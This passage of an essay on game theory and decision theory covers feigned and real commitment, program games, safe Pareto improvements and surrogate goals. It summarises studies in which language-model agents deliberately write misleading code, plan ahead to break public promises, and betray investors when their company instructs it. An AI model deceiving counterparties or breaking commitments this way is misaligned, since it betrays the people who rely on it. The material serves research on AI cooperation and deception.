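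Duclaux and colleagues consider the case where the assumption fails completely, so that each player can always replace her program with another that looks the same to her opponent but takes whatever action she likes. They prove that the equilibria in which neither player randomizes then have exactly the same outcomes as in the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players still defect even though they can read each other's programs.

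The assumption might also be merely probable. Suppose both players show CliqueBot, and one of them tries to have "always defect" act in its place. With probability e she succeeds and gets 3. If she fails, the other player notices and defects, and she gets 1. Trying is then worth

3e + (1 − e) = 1 + 2e

She gets 2 if she leaves her program alone, so she has no reason to try unless e is above one half. For a hitchhiker who shows the driver a program that will pay him, e would have to exceed 0.999, assuming the driver leaves her behind if he catches her.

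If failed attempts go unnoticed and leave CliqueBot in place, trying is worth 3e + 2(1 − e) = 2 + e, so any chance of success makes it worthwhile. Both players will then try. Each gets 2 if both fail, 3 if only she succeeds, 0 if only the other succeeds, and 1 if both succeed, for an average of 2 − e. This is still better than the 1 she would get by openly submitting "always defect". Cooperation becomes rarer as e rises, but it disappears entirely only when swaps are certain to work.

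Players could try to make the assumption hold by technical means. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that cryptographic mechanisms can support commitments between programs but introduce their own security and integrity risks.

Even when nobody can swap programs, each player may get only a rough idea of the other's program. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this with eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma. Each program received a probability for each possible opponent. It cooperated if the total probability of the opponents it would cooperate with reached a threshold, called its caution. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removed.

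At a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 14%, while programs that required certainty needed complete transparency. These figures depend on a convention about the unsolved proof-length problem. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still supports full cooperation, but without a single threshold.

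### Paying to simulate the other player

Reading a program takes effort, which a player might not want to spend. Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, study games in which only one player can inspect the other and must pay to do so. In their main example, Alice considers letting an AI system from a company called Bobble manage her $100,000 in savings. If the AI cooperates, it earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble split evenly. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, Bobble takes the whole $150,000. Alice expects Bobble to do this, so she keeps her money in the bank.

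Bobble then shares some of the AI's code, so that for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to simulate the AI and learn exactly what it will do. If d is the probability that it will defect, her options are worth the following, in thousands of dollars:

Trust it without looking: 25(1 − d) − 100d = 25 − 125d

Simulate it, and trust it only if it cooperates: 25(1 − d) − 7 = 18 − 25d

These are equal when d is 7%. Bobble gets $25,000 if its AI cooperates. If the AI defects, Bobble gets $150,000 when Alice trusts it blindly and nothing when she simulates it, so Bobble is indifferent if she trusts blindly one time in six. In equilibrium, the AI defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates it five times in six. She gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. The game still has an equilibrium in which Alice walks away.

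Some cheating survives because Alice would have no reason to pay for a simulation if Bobble were completely honest. She would stop checking, and Bobble could then gain $125,000 more by defecting than by cooperating. The goggles in Frank's model had the same effect. Although Alice's simulation never makes a mistake, a defecting AI still gets her money one time in six, so f is 1/6.

Cheaper simulation makes Bobble defect less often, but does not make Alice simulate more often. If a simulation cost $1,000, Bobble would defect only 1% of the time, and Alice would gain $23,750. She would still simulate Bobble five times in six, because that rate keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and Bobble's payoffs have not changed. If a simulation cost more than $20,000, it would never be worth buying, and the cooperative equilibrium would disappear.

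Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose distrust of the player who can be simulated is the only obstacle to cooperation. Then, barring certain ties in the payoffs, adding simulation creates an equilibrium that both players prefer to every equilibrium of the original game, as long as simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. In other games, simulation can hurt both players. For example, two people might start a business whose profits one of them protects with a password. If the other could simulate her choice of password, he could steal the money, so she would refuse to start the business.

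The model assumes that Alice simulates the same AI she will deal with, and that the AI cannot tell a simulation from a real interaction or react to the difference. Kovařík and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations, since a company might supply false code or change the code after sharing it. An AI that follows CDT and is unsure whether it is in a simulation may have its own reason to cooperate (discussed earlier under simulated predictions).

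### Language models as players and judges

For a long time, program games were mostly theoretical, because programs are hard for other programs to analyse. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that the three best entries in an open tournament in 2013 ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models can now do much of this analysis.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The models evidently used the logic of the code and not just its names and comments. The best of them, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code contained no comments or informative class names, and 84% of the time when every name was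 a meaningless string.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. They told some agents to maximize their payoff without deception, some to deceive where it helped, and some just to maximize their payoff. In each of ten runs, the agents rewrote their programs over ten stages, after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. Each program played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma or a coin-collecting game on a grid.

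The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often, and only they regularly wrote code whose main purpose was to mislead, but they did not do substantially better than their opponents. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the payoffs to simulate evolution, the plain payoff maximizers took over in the coin game. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of honest agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable.

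This is weaker evidence against feigning than it appears, because repetition may have restrained the deceivers as much as transparency did. The agents played the same opponent repeatedly, so a deceiver faced someone who had already seen her previous deception. The programs also used the opponent's code less after the first stage, as the agents came to rely on the history of play.

Glass replaces code with plain English. In his game, each strategy is a short text, and a language model decides what the strategy would do after reading the opponent's text. One player, the dictator, either splits 60 units equally or keeps them all, and every strategy plays both roles against every other strategy and itself. Mirror, which shares only with those who would share with it, scored highest of the nine strategies, with 59.1. Selfish, which never shares, came last with 40.4, and only the unconditionally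 generous strategy ever shared with it.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the judge, and two other models agreed with 96% and 98% of its 81 decisions. When two copies of Mirror meet, sharing and taking are both consistent with their texts, and the judge chose sharing. The payoffs also favour cooperation, because receiving a share is worth about five times what a dictator gives up by sharing. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a cooperator gives her partner only twice what she gives up.

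Glass argues that this game rewards functional over causal decision theory, because a causal reasoner who made each decision separately would always keep the money. But the person who writes a strategy chooses only its text, and CDT counts other dictators' responses to that text as effects of her choice. A causal decision theorist who expected to meet these nine strategies would therefore have good reason to submit Mirror. She could not feign the commitment, because the judge applies the text itself and she has no later chance to act differently.

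Causal decision theory does recommend defecting when players learn only that they are similar. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were, from 0% to 100%, to their opponent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an evidential decision theorist who read the score as the chance that both players would make the same choice would cooperate above 75%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level and tended to reason that it had no control over the other player's decision.

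It is much easier to be wrong about a similarity score than about whether two programs have identical text. Kundu and colleagues found that some models cooperated even when they learned only that a score existed but was unavailable, and that Gemini and Claude models responded to scores based on random noise. An opponent who planned to defect could do well against such players.

Language models also break promises that nothing enforces. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had three leading models play six repeated games in which each agent made a private plan, announced an action publicly and then acted. When agents departed from their announcements, they had usually planned to, and in the conditions with the most deception they had planned more than 90% of departures. The same model could be perfectly honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another.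 Some models treated announcements as binding and others did not, which produced gaps between their payoffs from the first round to the last. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) also concludes that leading models easily break public promises out of self-interest.

Enforceable commitments work much better. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models in four social dilemmas and measured how much of the possible gain from mutual cooperation the models achieved.

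| Arrangement | Share of the cooperative gain |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| Records of past behaviour, with changing partners | 23–32% |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% |
| A mediator that can act for the players | 70% |
| Binding contracts | 80% |

The mediators resemble the lawyers in the divorce. Each announces in advance what it will do depending on how many players delegate to it, and any player may decline to delegate. The models themselves proposed and voted on the mediators and contracts, so some of the remaining shortfall may come from poor proposals or from players who turned down good ones. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population that shifted towards the more successful models, both mediators and contracts achieved nearly all of the possible gain.

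## When is a gain from imitated commitment a fair improvement?

Binding contracts leave both players better off when both would otherwise defect, so neither has grounds for complaint. A gain from imitated commitment is harder to judge, partly because people mean different things by "fair". They may mean that the other player is no worse off, or that the imitator succeeded in the original game rather than in an easier one that replaced it. Decision theorists also call a problem fair when doing well in it reflects well on how a person chooses.

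### Who else gains?

Without commitment, two players in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 both defect and get 1. If one of them feigns a commitment to cooperate and the other believes her and cooperates, she defects and gets 3 while he gets 0. Their combined payoff rises from 2 to 3, but this is not a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, with two arrested bank robbers, the feigner goes free while her accomplice serves the sentence.

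A player who imitates both the signals and the conduct of a committed agent cooperates when the time comes, so both players get 2. Her partner has no reason to care about her motives unless he might later meet her in a situation where they would lead her to defect.

The driver in the desert loses $100 by rescuing a pretender, when he would have gained $900 from somebody who paid. If half of all hitchhikers are committed and his inspection is 99% accurate, he gains an average of $445 for each person he inspects, after subtracting his losses to pretenders. Trusting people who pass the inspection is therefore an improvement for him on average, but all of the gain comes from the committed hitchhikers.

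Real commitment can hurt the other player too, so a commitment's sincerity doesn't determine whether it benefits them. Schelling's house seller would have been better off if the buyer had never made his bet. In Bagwell's game, the leader's real commitment lowers the follower's payoff from 4 to 2, while a follower who falls for a feigned one gets 3.

### Improving on a game that nobody can predict

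These comparisons are easy because everyone agrees on what would have happened without commitment, but in many games nobody knows this. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives the example of two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want an oil-rich desert. Each has a commission of experts decide whether to send the army to demand the desert or to hold back.

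| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Aliceland demands** | −5, −5 | 2, 0 |
| **Aliceland holds back** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

If both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Each country could also disarm and send only its leader to make the demand, but an armed opponent would then invade, so neither commission would disarm on its own.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the two parliaments tell their commissions to choose only between unarmed options, and to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. The commissions then face the same payoff table as before. If they would both have made demands, they still do, but each country gets 1 from a standoff instead of −5 from a war. All other payoffs stay the same.

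This is a safe Pareto improvement, a change that is certain to give every player at least as much as the default would have. The parliaments can establish this without estimating the risk of war, by assuming only that their commissions ignore options that are worse whatever the other side does, and that the commissions play games with the same structure in the same way.

Suppose Aliceland's commission only pretends to dread a clash. It knows a standoff is really worth 1, so demanding the desert is better for it whatever Bobbesia does. If Bobbesia's commission foresees this but still treats a clash as worth −5, it holds back and gets 0. By default it might have got 1 or 2, so the change is no longer safe for Bobbesia. If both commissions pretend, both make demands and get 1, which is worse for a country that would otherwise have got 2.

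A country could also cheat more crudely by sending its army against an unarmed leader, which would give it 5 and the other country −5. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore have each commission play the harmless version only if the other has a matching instruction, and otherwise send the army. They prove that such a pair of instructions is an equilibrium, as long as each country's default payoff is at least as high as the lowest payoff the other could force on it. As with CliqueBot, this works only if the commissions will follow the instructions that each side reads.

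Reading a commission's attitudes may be difficult. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) instead studies promises that others can check by watching the game, such as a promise not to use a certain action. It also introduces token games, in which players first commit to how they will act in the real game depending on what is announced, and then announce moves that have no effect in themselves.

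A later paper, *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), adds side payments. In one example, a version of Chicken, two players each choose to dare or swerve. Player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0, but she would never choose this by default.

| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
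|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so nobody does worse in any row. If only player 1 announces that he dares, player 2 concedes in the real game and he gives her 3 of his 8. If both announce that they dare, they draw lots and really crash with probability 5/12. They can't eliminate the crash, because people would dare more often if daring carried no danger.

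If player 1 kept the whole 8, player 2 would see that he had broken his promise, but that would not be enough to stop him. The driver can also see that the hitchhiker has kept his $1,000. Promises of this kind still need a penalty or a contract to enforce them, though a court could at least tell whether someone kept them.

### Surrogate goals, real and pretended

Surrogate goals are a closely related idea for dealing with threats. Baumann (2017), in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines that Bob demands money from Alice and threatens to kill her if she refuses. To protect herself, Alice adopts a surrogate goal, an extra goal that is meaningless by her original standards. She comes to care intensely that nobody makes a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still hand over the money, but if she refuses and Bob carries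 out his threat, nobody dies.

Baumann asks whether Alice might do even better by only pretending to have changed her goals. Suppose the money is worth 10 to each of them, and carrying out either threat costs Bob 2. Death is worth −50 to Alice. She gives in to 80% of threats against her life, and Bob always carries out his threat if she refuses. Their average payoffs, judged by Alice's original goals, are as follows.

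| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| No surrogate goal | −18 | 7.6 |
| Real surrogate goal | −8 | 7.6 |
| Pretended goal, and she ignores the threat | 0 | −2 |
| Pretended goal, but she responds as if it were real | −8 | 7.6 |

Alice does best if she pretends to have a surrogate goal and then ignores the threat, but only at Bob's expense. He wastes 2 on a sphere that nobody minds, when he could have expected 7.6. If Alice instead gives in as often as she would with a real surrogate goal, Bob loses nothing and she still gains 10 on average, so both keep the improvement.

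Baumann answers that Bob might see through the pretence and threaten Alice's life after all. In this example, threatening her life is worth 7.6 to Bob whether or not she is pretending. Threatening the sphere is worth 7.6 if her goal is real but −2 if she would ignore the threat, so any suspicion that she is pretending gives him a reason to threaten her life instead.

Alice can compensate him for this risk by choosing a surrogate goal that is easier for him to threaten. If he lost nothing by making the sphere, threatening it would be worth 8 to him when her goal was real and 0 when it was not. He would then threaten the sphere as long as he thought there was less than a 5% chance that she was pretending.

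Responding as if the goal were real is also hard for a causal decision theorist. Once Bob has threatened to make the sphere, she loses 10 by giving in and nothing by refusing, so she will refuse unless she expects to meet him again. She is in the same position as the hitchhiker who has reached the city, and Bob can work this out too. Baumann notes that an updateless agent would not need to change her goals, because she would follow whichever rule for answering threats was best overall.

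The Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on preventing conflict between AI systems, makes a similar point in its research agenda. An agent doesn't need to acquire a new preference if she has a policy that makes her as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against her original goals. The agenda calls this "concession equivalence". If she has bound herself to such a policy, she is really committed, even though she is feigning her dislike of spheres.

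Observers may have trouble telling a real surrogate goal from a pretended one. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that people often infer what someone wants from what she does. Alice avoids danger every day, so Bob can easily believe that she values her life. But a good surrogate goal doesn't interfere with her ordinary life, so she never does anything about platinum spheres, and neither would a pretender. If her behaviour is Bob's only evidence, t and f are equal. She could make them differ by wasting resources on preventing spheres, which would defeat part of the purpose, or by letting Bob inspect how she makes decisions.

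Once Alice has a real surrogate goal and hates platinum spheres, she also has a reason to hide it, because anyone who knows can threaten her with the spheres. Baumann therefore suggests that she announce the change before making it.

A Pareto improvement is measured from the existing situation, however unjust, so Bob's losses count even though he is an extortionist. Both the real goal and the faithful imitation leave Alice 8 worse off than if Bob had never threatened her. Most people would probably say that Alice is entitled to fool him, but Baumann gives a practical reason for sparing the threatener. Threateners who lose from surrogate goals have a reason to punish people for adopting them, and they would aim the punishment at what people cared about before the change, such as their lives.

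### Tests with language models

Changing one's deepest goals at will is difficult for humans but may be easier for software. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy an entry in its business directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money spreading damaging rumours about his restaurant, and the surrogate threat is to burn the same amount. They wanted a model to give in to the surrogate threat as often as it had originally given in to the ordinary one.

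The researchers first needed sensible behaviour as a baseline. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones. More elaborate instructions produced more varied and reasonable responses.

Explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) gave the closest match, and a three-step procedure did nearly as well. The model first checks whether a message contains a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrites the message as the corresponding ordinary threat, then answers the rewritten message in a new context that doesn't mention surrogate goals.

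The new context matters because a model whose context showed that the threat was harmless might be less inclined to give in. A pretender in Alice's position faces the same temptation. The procedure removes it by withholding that fact from whoever makes the decision, much as leaving the envelope closed did in the earlier game.

Oesterheld and colleagues also checked for side effects, since this surrogate goal should not change how an agent acts when nobody has made a threat. They wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without any threat being involved. The three-step procedure changed the models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and the simple prompt changed them by more than 10 when the models answered without reasoning first.

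The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are much weaker than current ones, so the size of these effects may have changed. The experiments show that a model can respond as if a surrogate goal were real. They don't show that a suspicious opponent would believe it, because they included no threatener who needed convincing.

### Would both sides agree to it?

Even if a change is safe for everyone, each side might refuse to take part. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate this with two people whose AI assistants are arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one person and 1 to the other, and the second reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot, they don't meet.

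The users could instead submit programs that renegotiate. Each program chooses its user's favourite slot as before, but if these choices would clash and both programs have the same fallback, both switch to the third slot. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each user is willing to add such a fallback if she is certain that nobody will punish her for it. No punishment here means that a program that doesn't accept her fallback must treat her exactly as it would have if she had never offered one.

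In a more flexible version, programs specify sets of outcomes they would accept, and each user can secure at least the lowest payoff she gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling example this payoff is 1, which is what she would get by giving in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that renegotiation can't guarantee more than this, because each side may hold out for its favourite outcome.

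The assumption about punishment is open to question. When conflict becomes less harmful, people may bargain harder, just as insured drivers may take more risks. Suppose Alice really adopts the surrogate goal, but first arranges to give in to only 40% of threats against it, because she knows that refusing will no longer get her killed. Bob's average payoff from threatening the sphere then falls from 7.6 to 2.8. Alice is feigning that she will bargain as she did before, even though her goal is real.

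Bob can't detect this just by looking at her new policy, since he also needs to know what she would have done if surrogate goals had never been an option. The Center on Long-Term Risk distinguishes two conditions that he might impose:

- Participation independence: her demands are the same as if he had refused to take part.
- Foreknowledge independence: her demands are the same as if she had known in advance that he would refuse.

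An agent who demands 60% of a disputed resource from everyone satisfies participation independence. But she violates foreknowledge independence if she would have demanded only 50% had she known the other side would refuse to take part. The Center considers it an open question which condition the other side would require.

It may help if Alice adopts the surrogate goal before she decides how to answer threats. She would then make that decision as someone who dreads the sphere, so she would have no reason to be reckless. Bob might then need to verify only that her goal has changed, and not how she would have behaved in other circumstances. The Center plans to study whether this works. It also lists the risk that the two sides will insist on different safe improvements, which would give them a new source of conflict.

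### Has the game changed?

Binmore objects to Gauthier that people are hard to read, and also that readable dispositions change the game rather than solve it. If a player can choose a visible disposition and her partner responds to it, then choosing a disposition is itself a move, and the two are playing a larger game than the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation may well be rational in that larger game, but this doesn't make it rational in the prisoner's dilemma.

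Gauthier's payoffs for transparent players support the complaint, since becoming constrained never lowers a player's payoff, whereas cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma always does. Gauthier would not regard this as a refutation, because he rejects Binmore's more basic view that the rational act is always the one that maximizes expected utility.

Safe Pareto improvements change the game openly but are designed to preserve its structure. Sauerberg and Oesterheld require that, after clearly irrational actions are removed from both games, every remaining action in the old game has a counterpart in the new one. Each player's new payoffs must also equal her old ones multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. The token version of Chicken meets these requirements, but Gauthier's game of dispositions does not. It has only two different payoffs and the prisoner's dilemma has four, so nobody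 could infer from one how people would play the other.

Feigned commitment also changes the game, but only one player knows how. Bob thinks the game is the same as before, except that a sphere is at stake instead of Alice's life. If Alice is pretending, she loses nothing by refusing.

A causal decision theorist can accept Binmore's complaint, since she already treats choosing a disposition and later choosing an act as separate decisions. The complaint counts against anyone who justifies the cooperative act itself by the rewards of being readable. It does not settle how often people are in the larger game, which depends on how well they can read each other.

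### What makes a decision problem fair?

For any decision theory, one can invent a problem in which it does badly. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule of choosing whichever act comes first in the alphabet. This is a terrible way to make most decisions, but its followers would get rich if a reliable predictor rewarded exactly the people who used it. We could not judge the rule's merits by their wealth.

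To exclude such cases, Yudkowsky and Soares informally call a problem fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in that problem. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor cares only whether people take one box, not how or why they decide to. If the predictor scanned people's brains and withheld the million from everyone who followed CDT, Yudkowsky and Soares would agree that she was being unfair. It would also be unfair to reward people in one problem for what they would do in a different one.

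By this standard, a driver who predicts whether hitchhikers will pay is fair. A causal decision theorist who has posted a large enough bond will pay, so the driver takes her. A driver who refused to take any causal decision theorist, even one who has posted such a bond, would be unfair.

Detectors that reward other inner states are harder to classify. Kavka's billionaire pays people for intending to drink the toxin, whether or not they drink it. Taken literally, the offer is unfair because the money depends on a state of mind rather than an act. A pure lie detector has a similar defect unless people always know what they will do, which Yudkowsky and Soares assume.

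A driver who makes mistakes does not respond only to what people will do. If his mistakes are random, they affect everyone alike, and we can still compare ways of choosing by their average results. But if practised liars fool him more often than other people do, a pretender's success may be due to her acting rather than her decision theory.

The standard also has to cover hypothetical behaviour. A hitchhiker whom the driver leaves in the desert never reaches the cash machine, so her fate depends on what she would have done there. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz quotes a version of the paper he refereed, which referred to the agent's "actual and counterfactual behavior". With that addition, a driver who reads dispositions can also be fair, provided a disposition is nothing more than what a person would do.

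Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't yet make the idea of fairness precise. They describe a game that punishes anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular agent. The punishment depends only on how players act, yet that agent always loses, while players who reason differently may win.

Schwarz objects that even the informal standard favours the theory it is supposed to test, because the result varies with how "depends" is read. If it refers to evidence, EDT will often do better than functional decision theory. If it refers to causes, a causal decision theorist will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because her payoff depends on what is already in the opaque box, which she can't control. Functional decision theory seems to win only on a special reading, which Schwarz sees no independent reason to adopt.

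This objection seems right about comparisons between theories, but the distinction is still useful. A driver who rewards payment, unlike one who rewards a particular theory, gives hitchhikers a reason to buy bonds or change their character, and accepts anyone who will pay as a result. This difference matters to a causal decision theorist who is deciding how to prepare, whatever she thinks about Newcomb's problem.

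### Do these games reward irrationality?

The usual defence of CDT is that some situations reward people for being irrational, and that losing out in them isn't evidence of a bad choice. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute versions of this defence to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, David Lewis, and James Joyce. As they summarise Joyce's argument, leaving $1,000 behind in Newcomb's problem is as pointless as giving up smoking to get rid of the smoking lesion, even though people who leave the money tend to end up rich.

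Schwarz gives blackmail as another example. A victim who can save his reputation by paying should pay, but a blackmailer who foresees this will target him. If she knew he was irrational enough to refuse, she would leave him alone. Functional decision theory recommends refusing even after the blackmail has arrived. In an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a blackmailer demands $1,000 to stop the release of information, which would cost the victim $1,000,000. The theory recommends refusing as long as people who would refuse have less than a one in a thousand chance of being blackmailed by mistake. Schwarz finds this advice insane when the victim already has the letter and will never be in such a situation again.

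Parfit extends this point in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001). Two people live on a desert island, and the first regularly threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to enslave the second. The second protects his freedom by acquiring a disposition to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. If it is rational to act on any disposition that it was rational to acquire, the second person should keep the coconut and die. Gauthier once accepted this conclusion but later revised his view.

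Someone who had only feigned indifference to threats would hand over the coconut and live. Feigning has this advantage whenever deterrence fails, because a pretender doesn't have to carry out the act she hoped would never be necessary. But if the first person could read her, he would never have been deterred from threatening her.

A commenter on Schwarz's post suggested that the agent benefits from being thought irrational, not from being irrational. The best outcome would be for the predictor to expect the agent to take one box and for the agent then to take both, just as a clever person can benefit from passing for a fool. Schwarz agreed that being thought irrational is what helps, but replied that actually being irrational would also be better in one sense, since the predictor would then very likely have supplied the million. Who is right in a given case depends on f, which is only 0.01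 for a 99% accurate predictor.

Schwarz also thinks an agent can get the benefits of apparent irrationality in a less drastic way, by caring about different things. A victim with enough pride would rather be ruined than submit to blackmail, so CDT tells him to refuse. A prisoner who cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own will stay silent. If Schwarz were designing an agent to succeed in a world like ours, he would make it follow CDT and care what happens to others. Its commitments would be real, and it would never have to choose an act it considered worse.

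Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an appeal to rewarded irrationality can explain why a theory with independent faults does well in one odd case. They think EDT is such a theory because it also gives bad advice about smoking. But the appeal begs the question against a new theory, because the two sides disagree about whether taking one box is irrational.

Defenders of CDT can make their case by comparing what was available to each person, without calling anyone irrational. With a 99% accurate predictor, people who take both boxes find an average of $11,000 in them and take all of it. People who take one box have an average of $991,000 in front of them and leave $1,000 behind. The second group ends up much richer only because it had better opportunities. Ian Wells has defended this reply. He also argues that in another problem, evidential decision theorists end up poorer than causal ones who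 had the same opportunities. Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, disputes this.

The comparison looks different in the desert case, where a hitchhiker who will pay and one who won't face the same driver at the start. If cheap commitment devices are for sale, both can buy one, and CDT recommends doing so. A pretender who doesn't buy one and is left behind hasn't followed CDT's advice, so her failure doesn't count against the theory.

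If there is no device, someone who will simply pay expects $989,010 and a causal decision theorist expects $10,000. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the two had the same opportunity and that the causal decision theorist loses the lift through her own choice, because nothing physically prevents her from paying at the cash machine and the driver asks for nothing else. A defender of CDT would answer that she makes the best choice available to her each time, since she could not choose in the desert to be someone who would pay, and could no longer gain by paying once she was in the city. On this view, she is unlucky to meet a driver who can read her so well.
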